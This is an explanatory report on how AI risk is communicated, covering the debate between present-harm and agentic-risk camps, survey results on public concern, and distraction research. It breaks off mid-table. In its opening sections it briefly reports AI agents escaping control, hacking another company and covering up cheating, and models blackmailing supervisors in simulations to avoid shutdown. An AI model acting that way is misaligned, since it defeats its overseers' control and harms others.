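# Communicating AI risk when harms from today's tools and risks from autonomous agents are discussed together

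## The two kinds of concern and the dispute over raising them together

People who warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI) raise two kinds of concern. One is harm from systems that people and organisations use as tools. The other is that systems that plan and act over many steps may do damage nobody asked for. Some campaigners, researchers and journalists raise only one of these concerns, and others raise both in the same article or speech. Whether it helps to raise them together depends on how audiences respond, but the public dispute over it that began in 2023 was mostly about AI itself.

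*Tool harm* is harm that arises when people or organisations use, misuse or rely on an AI system that does not pursue goals on its own. One example is hiring software that marks down applicants from one group. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to calling a biased decision about someone's job or credit score a mere "misalignment". Another example is deepfake pornography, where a person chooses the victim and uses software to make the picture.

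*Agentic risk* is the risk that an AI system that plans and acts over many steps will cause harm nobody told it to cause. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* uses as its main example a July 2026 episode in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the company's control and hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a broadcaster's summary of the American debate, mentions reports of a milder case, in which models in controlled simulations tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down.

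Some cases fall between the two definitions. When a criminal orders an agent to empty a bank account, the harm is not agentic risk because a person gave the instruction, yet the system is still pursuing a goal. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that sorts risks by cause, has a third category for harm that arises from the interaction of humans and AI.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to steer its future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives examples of writers using "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" as apparent synonyms, including one from an article by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and proposes reserving "existential" for extinction. The wider definition above is more useful for public messages, because people could lose control of advanced AI and still survive.

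### Three differences inside one contrast

The usual contrast between "present harms" and "future agents" combines three distinctions: who acts (a person using the system, or the system itself), when the harm occurs (now or later), and how severe it is.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) identifies four dimensions in the related labels "near-term" and "long-term", which AI researchers apply to their own field: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they are. One author had defined "near-term" by date and "long-term" by the power of the technology. Confusing these dimensions can lead to misdirected objections. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about how severe the effects of superhuman AI could be with a survey in which experts did not expect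 such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon.

Crossing the actor with the time gives four cells, each with its own kind of case.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A person uses the system | A biased hiring tool | A biological attack planned with AI help |
| The system itself acts | An agent that breaks into a company (2026) | A loss of human control over advanced AI |

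Neither axis determines how severe a harm is. A biological attack could kill enormous numbers of people even with humans in control throughout. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies risks by cause and severity separately, and places biological risk under misuse rather than misalignment. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two sceptics of estimates of the probability of catastrophe, also argues that software "need not be autonomous" to do terrible damage. The harm from the hiring tool could also become severe. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

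Who acts is also open to dispute. The two essayists see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, though they accept that the agents violated instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up cheating. The table relies only on the weaker claim that no person told the system to take those steps.

Comparing present harms with future agents, such as the hiring tool with the loss of control, changes the actor, the date and the severity all at once. If readers worry more about the hiring tool, they may find a human culprit easier to picture, care more about this year than about 2040, or doubt that anything so large will happen. The comparison doesn't show which reason applies. For every survey and experiment in the following sections, it therefore matters which of the three differences the researchers varied and which others changed along with it.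 Researchers can separate these differences. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) wrote four risk scenarios for a survey of AI researchers and checked that the scenarios differed in both imminence and level of risk.

### How the dispute became public in 2023

Prunkl and Whittlestone described hostility between two camps as early as 2020. One side called long-term worries a distraction, and some on the other side replied that long-term problems far outweighed any nearer ones. In 2023 the dispute reached the newspapers. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter received more than 30,000 signatures. Bristow and colleagues recount that researchers working to reduce the harms of AI criticized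 it for giving speculative risks too much attention. On 15 May two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), urged readers to "focus our attention on problems of today".

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Meta's leaders did not sign.

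The sentence is less specific than the table. It states how severe the harm could be but not who or what would cause it, or when, so it covers both an engineered plague and a runaway machine. This is an example of *framing*, the choice of which aspects of a subject to make prominent, including its cause, its victim and its remedy. The Center chose this framing deliberately. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the Center acknowledges a "broad spectrum" of urgent risks and then explains that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. In its press release, the Center also called it crucial to deal with the harms that people already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks.

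The press release was thus a *combined message*, meaning one that presents both tool harms and agentic risk. It was hardly a *linked message*, which also states a connection between the two, such as a shared cause, a shared remedy or an intermediate case. The critics were responding to the famous sentence, which was neither kind of message.

At the end of June the editors of *Nature* published "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called stories about existential risk fearmongering and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial at some length to rebut it.

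In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in August, Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argued for focusing on present harms. These included wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by the software that manages workers. They contrasted these harms with the extinction statement and with the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to President Biden that summer, which they considered toothless. They also argued that language models produce fluent text without understanding it, that the rogue machine is therefore a fantasy, and that the research behind it is largely corporate work that outsiders cannot check. The magazine later printed the article under a blunter title, "Theoretical AI Harms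 Are a Distraction".

Two claims are mixed together here, and they need different evidence. The first is about machines, that agents will never escape human control. The second, known as the distraction hypothesis, is about people, that talk of existential risk reduces their attention to present harms. Whether the second claim is true does not depend on whether the risk is real. Bristow and colleagues find the deepest disagreement in the first claim. One camp thinks that engineers will eventually build agents nobody can control, and the other gives this a negligible probability for the foreseeable future. The quarrels over urgency, money and good faith follow from that disagreement.

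Some writers wanted both kinds of risk discussed. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in *TIME* that August, argued that the larger danger is no reason to keep quiet about present harms. Price asks why people should not care about both, since whoever regulates AI will have to deal with both. His main argument is that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it, so those who want to set existential risk aside bear a heavy burden of proof. He considers the objection that this rule would forbid almost anything once somebody imagines a big enough disaster, and answers that the estimated probabilities for AI are far from tiny. This seems sound as an argument about what institutions should study, but it does not address the claim about people's attention, since a risk may deserve attention and still crowd out another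 when a newspaper puts it on the front page.

The agent incidents of 2026 did not end the dispute. In May, before the Hugging Face break-in, Bender complained of "unsubstantiated claims of power" from AI companies (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). In November, months after the break-in, she said in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story about an inevitable, all-powerful machine. Other people fit neither camp. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown and, TVW reports, most fears centralised control of AI, a severe danger in which the actors are human. McQue's guide for American radio listeners, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes a range of competing voices instead of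 two sides.

### How divided the researchers are

Research on harms from today's tools is mostly called AI ethics, and research on risks from autonomous agents is mostly called AI safety. Bristow and colleagues dislike both labels because biased policing software is a safety issue for the people it harms, and what people today owe future generations is an ethical question.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers in AI safety, AI ethics or both, drawn from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, from which Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people.

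That conclusion looks too strong. With the labels "safety" and "ethics" shuffled at random across the same network, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few authors having very many co-authors. Also, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had keywords from both fields in their work. The connection rate between the fields is better evidence of a gap. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author connect, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

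Ethics and safety researchers are distant from each other but rarely openly hostile, at least in print. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted 3,555 papers, half from each field, by how much each engaged with the other field and how far it joined the two sets of concerns. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the other field's concerns beside their own without working through the differences, 59 tried to connect the two, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers attacked the other side more than four times as often as safety papers did (1.48% against 0.34%).

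Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring counts any paper that does not discuss the other field as disengaged. This includes papers with no particular reason to discuss it, such as a paper on noisy sensor data that does not mention hiring. A language model did the scoring, and its agreement with the researchers was modest at first (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for joining, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement reached 0.68 and 0.62 only after the researchers had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgements. The study also left out social media, where much of the dispute takes place. Still, 32 papers in 3,555 is hard to reconcile with the public picture of two opposing camps.

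Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, and found a division over methods. Technical researchers valued studies with human participants less than others did, and collaborated less across disciplines. Most of the sample came through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so researchers who avoid the other side are probably missing from the sample.

The common ground between the two camps matters as much to communicators as the gap. According to Bristow and colleagues, both camps want firm regulation and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously, so a message linking the two concerns could offer regulation as a shared remedy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest a shared cause, in that today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control might lie on one continuum of unequal power and shrinking human agency. The public may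 or may not find either link convincing.

### What a message might change

A communicator who raises both concerns may want any of several results, and a message can achieve one without achieving another. *Concern* is how worried people say they are about an issue. *Salience* is how high they rank it among all issues. *Belief* is whether they accept a claim as true. When the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought that AI threatens humanity's future, it reported a belief. The poll figure doesn't show whether those people worry about it or would rank AI above food prices. The word "priority" in the extinction statement is a call for salience, and critics fear that harms from today's tools will lose salience.

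Trust consists of *message credibility*, whether people believe the claim, and *source credibility*, whether they trust the person or body making it. A warning can have one without the other. According to AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay on the warnings of 2026, most commentators treated the warnings as either true or insincere, and few considered that they might be sincere but wrong. A reader can also accept a warning but distrust the company that issued it.

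*Policy support* is agreement with a particular measure, such as mandatory testing, and *action* is what people then do, from voting to giving money. Worry does not reliably lead to either. AI as Normal Technology notes that in 2019 an international report warned of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person per year. At least eleven high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, but governments never carried out most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed, apparently because voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation.

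## What surveys find when people are asked about each kind of risk

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, an American poll published on 30 September 2026, covered both kinds of risk. In the poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat). When asked to choose which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity, and 12% had no opinion. According to a news summary, Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, and the margin of error was 3.5 points.

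Since 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of the respondents were concerned about human survival and also worried more about human users than about agents. These answers are compatible, because someone can be very worried about two things and still name only one when the pollster accepts only one answer.

The two questions also differ in content. The first is about future systems and human survival, while the second gives no date and doesn't say that the harm would be fatal. The forced choice therefore can't explain all of the fall from 73% to 33%. Taken alone, the choice is a cleaner comparison than most, because both options have humanity as the victim and neither has a date, so only the actor changes. The 52–33 result therefore isn't evidence that people care more about present harms than about future ones.

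The choice also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. The 52% includes, with equal weight, people who find human users slightly more worrying and people who think rogue agents are a fantasy. It doesn't by itself support the conclusion of Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

### When people rate each risk separately

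A week earlier, CBS News and the polling firm YouGov had asked about the same two actors in a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. The order is the same as when Quinnipiac asked people to choose between the two, but here a majority reported each worry. Comparing these two polls isolates the effect of question form better than comparing Quinnipiac's two questions, because both polls contrast AI acting on its own with people using it. The comparison is still imperfect because the pollsters, samples and wording differ.

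When people rate each outcome separately, the percentages don't have to add up to 100%. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of respondents expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected it to have valuable ones, so many evidently expected both.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September how important various aims should be for the US government. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Scripps News carried the story under the same title on 8 October 2026. Only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, so respondents did distinguish between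 the aims. Still, these are ratings of policy aims, and "human control" is vague. Respondents could have been thinking of a runaway agent, or of an insurer's software that rejects claims with no employee checking.

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the AP, said his main concern about AI was job loss, including the loss of his own job. He then brought up the robots in *Terminator*. He would probably count as worried about jobs if a survey made him choose one risk, but he might well count as worried about both jobs and autonomous AI if he rated each risk separately.

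In the newest of these polls, conducted from 9 to 13 October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults how high the risk of various consequences was. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the shares who saw a "high risk": 73% for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% for the elimination of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction. The hacking item could describe tool harm or agentic risk, because it covers both a criminal who orders a break-in and an agent that starts one unprompted. The extinction item is far more severe than the others and also doesn't specify a cause.

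A third of the public sees a high risk of extinction, and three-quarters are concerned about human survival. These findings are compatible because "high risk" is mostly a judgement of likelihood. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty might reasonably be very concerned and still not call the risk high.

Totals also depend on which answers are counted. From 13 to 15 September, the firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults, on behalf of Politico, to grade the danger that AI will destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together these make 63%, which The Express Tribune reported under the headline *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Without the "moderate" group the total is 37%, close to the ABC figure. Public First put the same question to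 more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. A Ukrainian summary, IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), reports that the total for all three answers ranged from 55% to 65% across the six countries, and that an average of 12% chose "almost certain".

The most detailed set of separate ratings dates from before the July incidents. Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens and showed each of them a random ten of fifteen possible results of AI. Deepfakes worried people most, with 63% very concerned, followed by a decline of human oversight in decision-making (57%) and the spread of political propaganda (56%). Fewer were very concerned about job losses (45%) or the creation of harmful weapons (44%). The reinforcement of societal biases came last at 37%, although biased software is a standard example in the research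 on present harms. Some people may not have known what the phrase meant, since 19% were unsure about it, more than for any other item.

In a separate question at the end of the same survey, 18% were very concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 27% were somewhat concerned. Each of the fifteen other outcomes worried more people. This large gap doesn't show that people worry less about agents, because none of the fifteen items describes a system acting on its own. Extinction also differs from deepfakes in severity, timing and likelihood, as well as in who or what causes the harm.

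One poll covers a future danger that would come from people using AI. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) describes a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, in which nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. The survey question was about likelihood, not concern, but the result suggests that people are willing to take an AI danger seriously when it may be two decades away, provided they can picture who would be behind it.

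Separate ratings have their own weakness, because people tend to agree with any plausible statement a pollster reads to them. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo, and 61% considered it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025). The following spring, 54% told YouGov that AI already was, or was likely to become, more intelligent than people. Opinion may have changed in those five months, but the opposite wording of the two questions is at least as good an explanation.

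### When one answer excludes another

*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, an essay the Foundation for American Innovation published on 27 July 2026, describes another forced choice. Voters were asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards the economy. Like Quinnipiac's respondents, they put the more familiar danger first. This result is harder to interpret, though, because the two options differ in severity and probably in timing, as well as in who acts.

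The answer options also affect how radical the public looks on policy. Public First asked people whether AI is already advanced enough and further development should pause, or whether work on more powerful models should continue because of the benefits. In the American sample, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. Less than two weeks later, Quinnipiac University offered four positions on what AI companies should do. Only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. The lower support for a halt surely reflects the milder option on Quinnipiac's list rather than a sudden change in opinion.

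Poll results on competition with China are similarly puzzling. In a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, Reuters and Ipsos asked which mattered more for the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Yet in a CBS News poll the same week, most people said the country must develop AI faster than China, and most also wanted development to slow down. Respondents who wanted both safety and a lead could say so in the CBS poll, but the Reuters/Ipsos question made them choose one.

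Questions about policy support are more informative when they state a trade-off. Quinnipiac found that 91% considered it important to establish guardrails for AI, a question that mentioned no drawback. It also found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. The second figure is stronger evidence of support because those respondents accepted slower development. Distrust of the industry may contribute to this support, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Demand for regulation was already high in the spring YouGov survey, in which 75% wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more.

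None of these results measures salience. Someone who is "very concerned" about AI ending humanity may go months without thinking about it, and a poll on AI cannot detect this because its questions bring the subject to mind. The closest result comes from 2023, when YouGov first asked about AI and extinction and found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more Americans than AI did. That comparison still covers only causes of extinction, and leaves out concerns such as rent, health care and crime.

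### Which changes since 2025 rest on identical questions

Our World in Data, a research site that charts long-run trends, notes that most surveys of opinion on AI are one-time snapshots, with two recurring YouGov surveys among the few exceptions. The best series on existential risk also comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. The figures below come from the 2023 launch of the question, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, YouGov (2025) and the spring 2026 survey.

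| Interviews | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first poll | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | not reported | not reported | 36% |
| March 2025 | not reported | not reported | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Concern has risen eight points since March 2025, which is probably more than sampling error would produce, but it has not risen since 2023. The surveys are not perfectly comparable, because the first had 20,810 respondents and only three questions, while the latest had about 1,100 respondents who had already answered many questions about AI. Still, the simplest reading is that concern dipped in 2024 and had recovered by mid-2025.

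Worries about more ordinary harms rose over the same months. Between March and June 2025, the share very concerned about deepfakes went from 58% to 63%, and the share very concerned about dependence on technology went from 45% to 50%. In spring 2026 the figures were 63% and 49%. The share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% the next spring. Most of the change on YouGov's questions happened in the first half of 2025.

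Quinnipiac also found concern rising before the summer of 2026 when it repeated questions from April 2025. In a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in mid-March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same period (Quinnipiac University, 2026, trend tables).

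That rise is in a belief about the economy, and personal worry has barely increased. In YouGov's surveys, 35% of employed people were concerned in June 2025 about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI, and 36% were in spring 2026. In the spring survey, 64% of all respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 41% of workers expected it to do so in their own industry. Apparently, people can believe a warning about jobs without feeling that it applies to them.

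The Pew Research Center, which asks every year how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel, has found much less movement. In its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share "more concerned than excited" was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. About 37% now choose the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", and they could become considerably more worried without changing their answer.

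Young adults have become more negative about AI while overall opinion has stayed flat. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. The rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the same trend and links it to worry about jobs.

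Concern about AI has also recently become divided by politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Other polls that autumn showed a similar gap. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap is smaller for remedies, since most people in both parties told AP-NORC that human control and the protection of workers were important. So an audience that disagrees about the size of the danger may still agree on some remedies.

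Many other comparisons fail because the wording changed. In May 2026, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% found the pace of AI development too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll. In late September, the AP-NORC figure was 64%. Treating these two figures as a trend would suggest that Americans grew calmer during the months when agents broke into a company and AI executives called for a slowdown. A Fox News poll put the figure at 6 in 10, but it asked registered voters about the *use* of AI, not its development. Because the three pollsters asked different questions, the differences between their results don't show whether opinion changed.

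### Whether the July 2026 incidents changed opinion

Concern about human survival was 45% in YouGov's spring poll and 73% in Quinnipiac's September poll, with the Hugging Face break-in halfway between them. Most of that 28-point difference could come from the questions. YouGov asked about AI causing "the end of the human race", whereas Quinnipiac asked whether future systems "could potentially" threaten survival, which is much easier to worry about. YouGov also recorded 18% as "not sure", while only about 2% in Quinnipiac's poll fell outside the four levels of concern, so nearly everyone was counted as either concerned or not concerned.

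Two repeated questions span the summer, and their results moved in different directions. The share telling Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% in March to 53% in September, which Quinnipiac calls little changed. In the monthly Reuters/Ipsos question, the share seeing a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. A three-point change between two samples of that size could be due to chance. Both questions are also about AI in general, even though a person could become much more afraid of autonomous agents and still find that the chatbot on their phone does more good than harm.

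The questions that do mention autonomous systems have no earlier results for comparison. Quinnipiac's release gives no previous result for its question about choosing between humans and agents. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), which reports on the network's May poll, covers jobs and government policy but not models acting on their own. The rise YouGov found among liberals comes from a repeated question about extinction, but the two results it compares are three years apart.

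Even a clear rise in worry between June and September could have several causes. By the time of the September polls, researchers had publicly left Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and the heads of the largest AI companies had called for a slower pace. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news of those calls. Public First conducted its interviews during that news coverage, about two months after the break-in. Any increase in worry might have been a reaction to the agents, to the executives, or to the quarrel between the executives and President Trump, who called the warnings a hoax.

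Surveys that interviewed people both before and after the break-in could provide better evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, but some or all of the second group answered too early to have heard of the break-in. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August, so its interviews began before the break-in and continued after it. Comparing its answers from before and after the news, adjusted for differences between early and late respondents, would come closer to isolating the incident's effect than any of the trends above. The Rutgers sample is not random, but the interviews ended before the executives' September appeals, so the appeals could not have influenced the answers.

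## Whether warnings about future AI reduce concern about present harms

Between March and June 2025, YouGov's surveys found that more Americans had become worried about human extinction from AI, and more about deepfakes. This is only weak evidence against the distraction hypothesis, which predicts that worry about extinction will reduce worry about deepfakes. Polls measure only what happened, and worry about deepfakes might have risen even faster if nobody had been talking about extinction.

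Critics reason that people have limited attention for public dangers, so warnings about extinction leave less for present harms, such as biased hiring software. They also assume, but seldom say, that this attention would otherwise have gone to other AI harms. Someone who reads about rogue machines for ten minutes might otherwise have read about football. A frightening article about AI could also lead the same reader to look for other problems with AI, which would increase attention to present harms.

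The hypothesis about attention could mean that people who read about extinction worry less about bias, or that funders, journalists and legislators shift money, coverage and hearing time away from present harms. Either could be true without the other. For example, a foundation could switch its whole AI budget to extinction research while the public worried about deepfakes as much as before. The 2023 *Nature* editorial was mostly about who shapes regulation, and so about institutions, whereas the best evidence is about individuals.

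### The finite pool of worry

The claim that attention is limited usually rests on the "finite pool of worry", an idea from research on environmental opinion. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that when one danger becomes more prominent, concern about others falls. The 2008 recession seemed to support this. Studies in Britain and the United States found that concern about climate change weakened and that people became more willing to doubt that the problem was real or serious.

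COVID-19 provided a harder test of whether people have a fixed amount of worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 2,777 British residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. If worry is fixed, concern about climate change should have fallen sharply by then. Yet on three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to the respondent's own family, it fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Answers to four of five questions about whether climate change is real and whether people are causing it moved slightly towards more belief. All these shifts were less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

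The researchers also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43% of respondents chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

People talked about the climate much less during the pandemic, apparently without coming to think it any less serious. In a collection of about 124 million tweets sent from Britain, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. The comparison is loose, since the tweeters and the panel members were mostly different people. The panel questions also measured beliefs about the problem rather than worry, and Evensen and colleagues recommend that later studies measure worry too. School strikes and the Australian wildfires fell within the same fourteen months and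 could have offset the effect of the pandemic, although respondents who had heard of such events did not change their views more than others.

*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews other studies of the pandemic, which had conflicting results. One found a small fall in climate concern in Norway, and another found a rise across several European countries. In a multi-country study, Sisco and colleagues found that attention to climate change fell while worry mostly held up or grew, as in Britain. They therefore distinguish a finite pool of *attention* from a finite pool of worry. Applied to the AI dispute, this distinction would allow the institutional version of the distraction hypothesis to be true and the individual version false.

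Błaszczyk and Dyczek conducted their own study in Ukraine during the war. A Kyiv polling institute telephoned 2,014 Ukrainian adults for them in September and October 2023. Respondents rated how far the war had changed their lives, from 0 to 10, and how much they worried about suffering bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Just over half rated the war's impact at 10. Of this group, 56% reported high climate concern, compared with 44% of those who rated the war's impact at 5 or lower. The fixed-pool view implies the opposite, that the people most affected by the war should have the least worry to spare for climate change. After adjustment for age, gender, region and type of settlement, the most affected group's odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times those of the least affected group. People who rated the impact between 6 and 9 did not differ significantly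 from the least affected.

These interviews took place at one point in time, so they can't show that the war caused the worry. Some people choose an extreme answer on any survey scale, and some worry about everything. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also accept that respondents may have confused climate change with environmental damage from the war. Even so, a fixed pool of worry seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

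In a less reassuring experiment from their review, Genschel and colleagues found that mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policy, compared with a message about the climate alone. The competing danger was part of the message itself, which is closer to a communicator's situation than a pandemic is. The participants were also not living through the war, unlike the Ukrainians.

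Climate research only partly answers this question because it concerns worry about a virus and about climate change, which are separate subjects. A biased hiring tool and a runaway agent are both AI, and worry about one might reduce or increase worry about the other.

### Three experiments with AI headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested whether warnings about future AI reduce individuals' concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses. Study 1 began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited all participants through Prolific, a company that finds participants for online research, and nobody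 took part in more than one study.

Each experiment used the same design. One group read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

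Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 the main measure was *capability*, or how likely participants thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that participants were confusing how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood*, whether the outcome would occur within ten years, and *impact*, how significant it would be if it did. Study 3 used all three measures. Separating likelihood from impact matters for the distraction hypothesis because someone who has just read about extinction might still expect biased software to be just as common but consider it less important.

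The table shows the effect of the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P value accounts for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies, since testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance. A P value of 0.00 means less than 0.005.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
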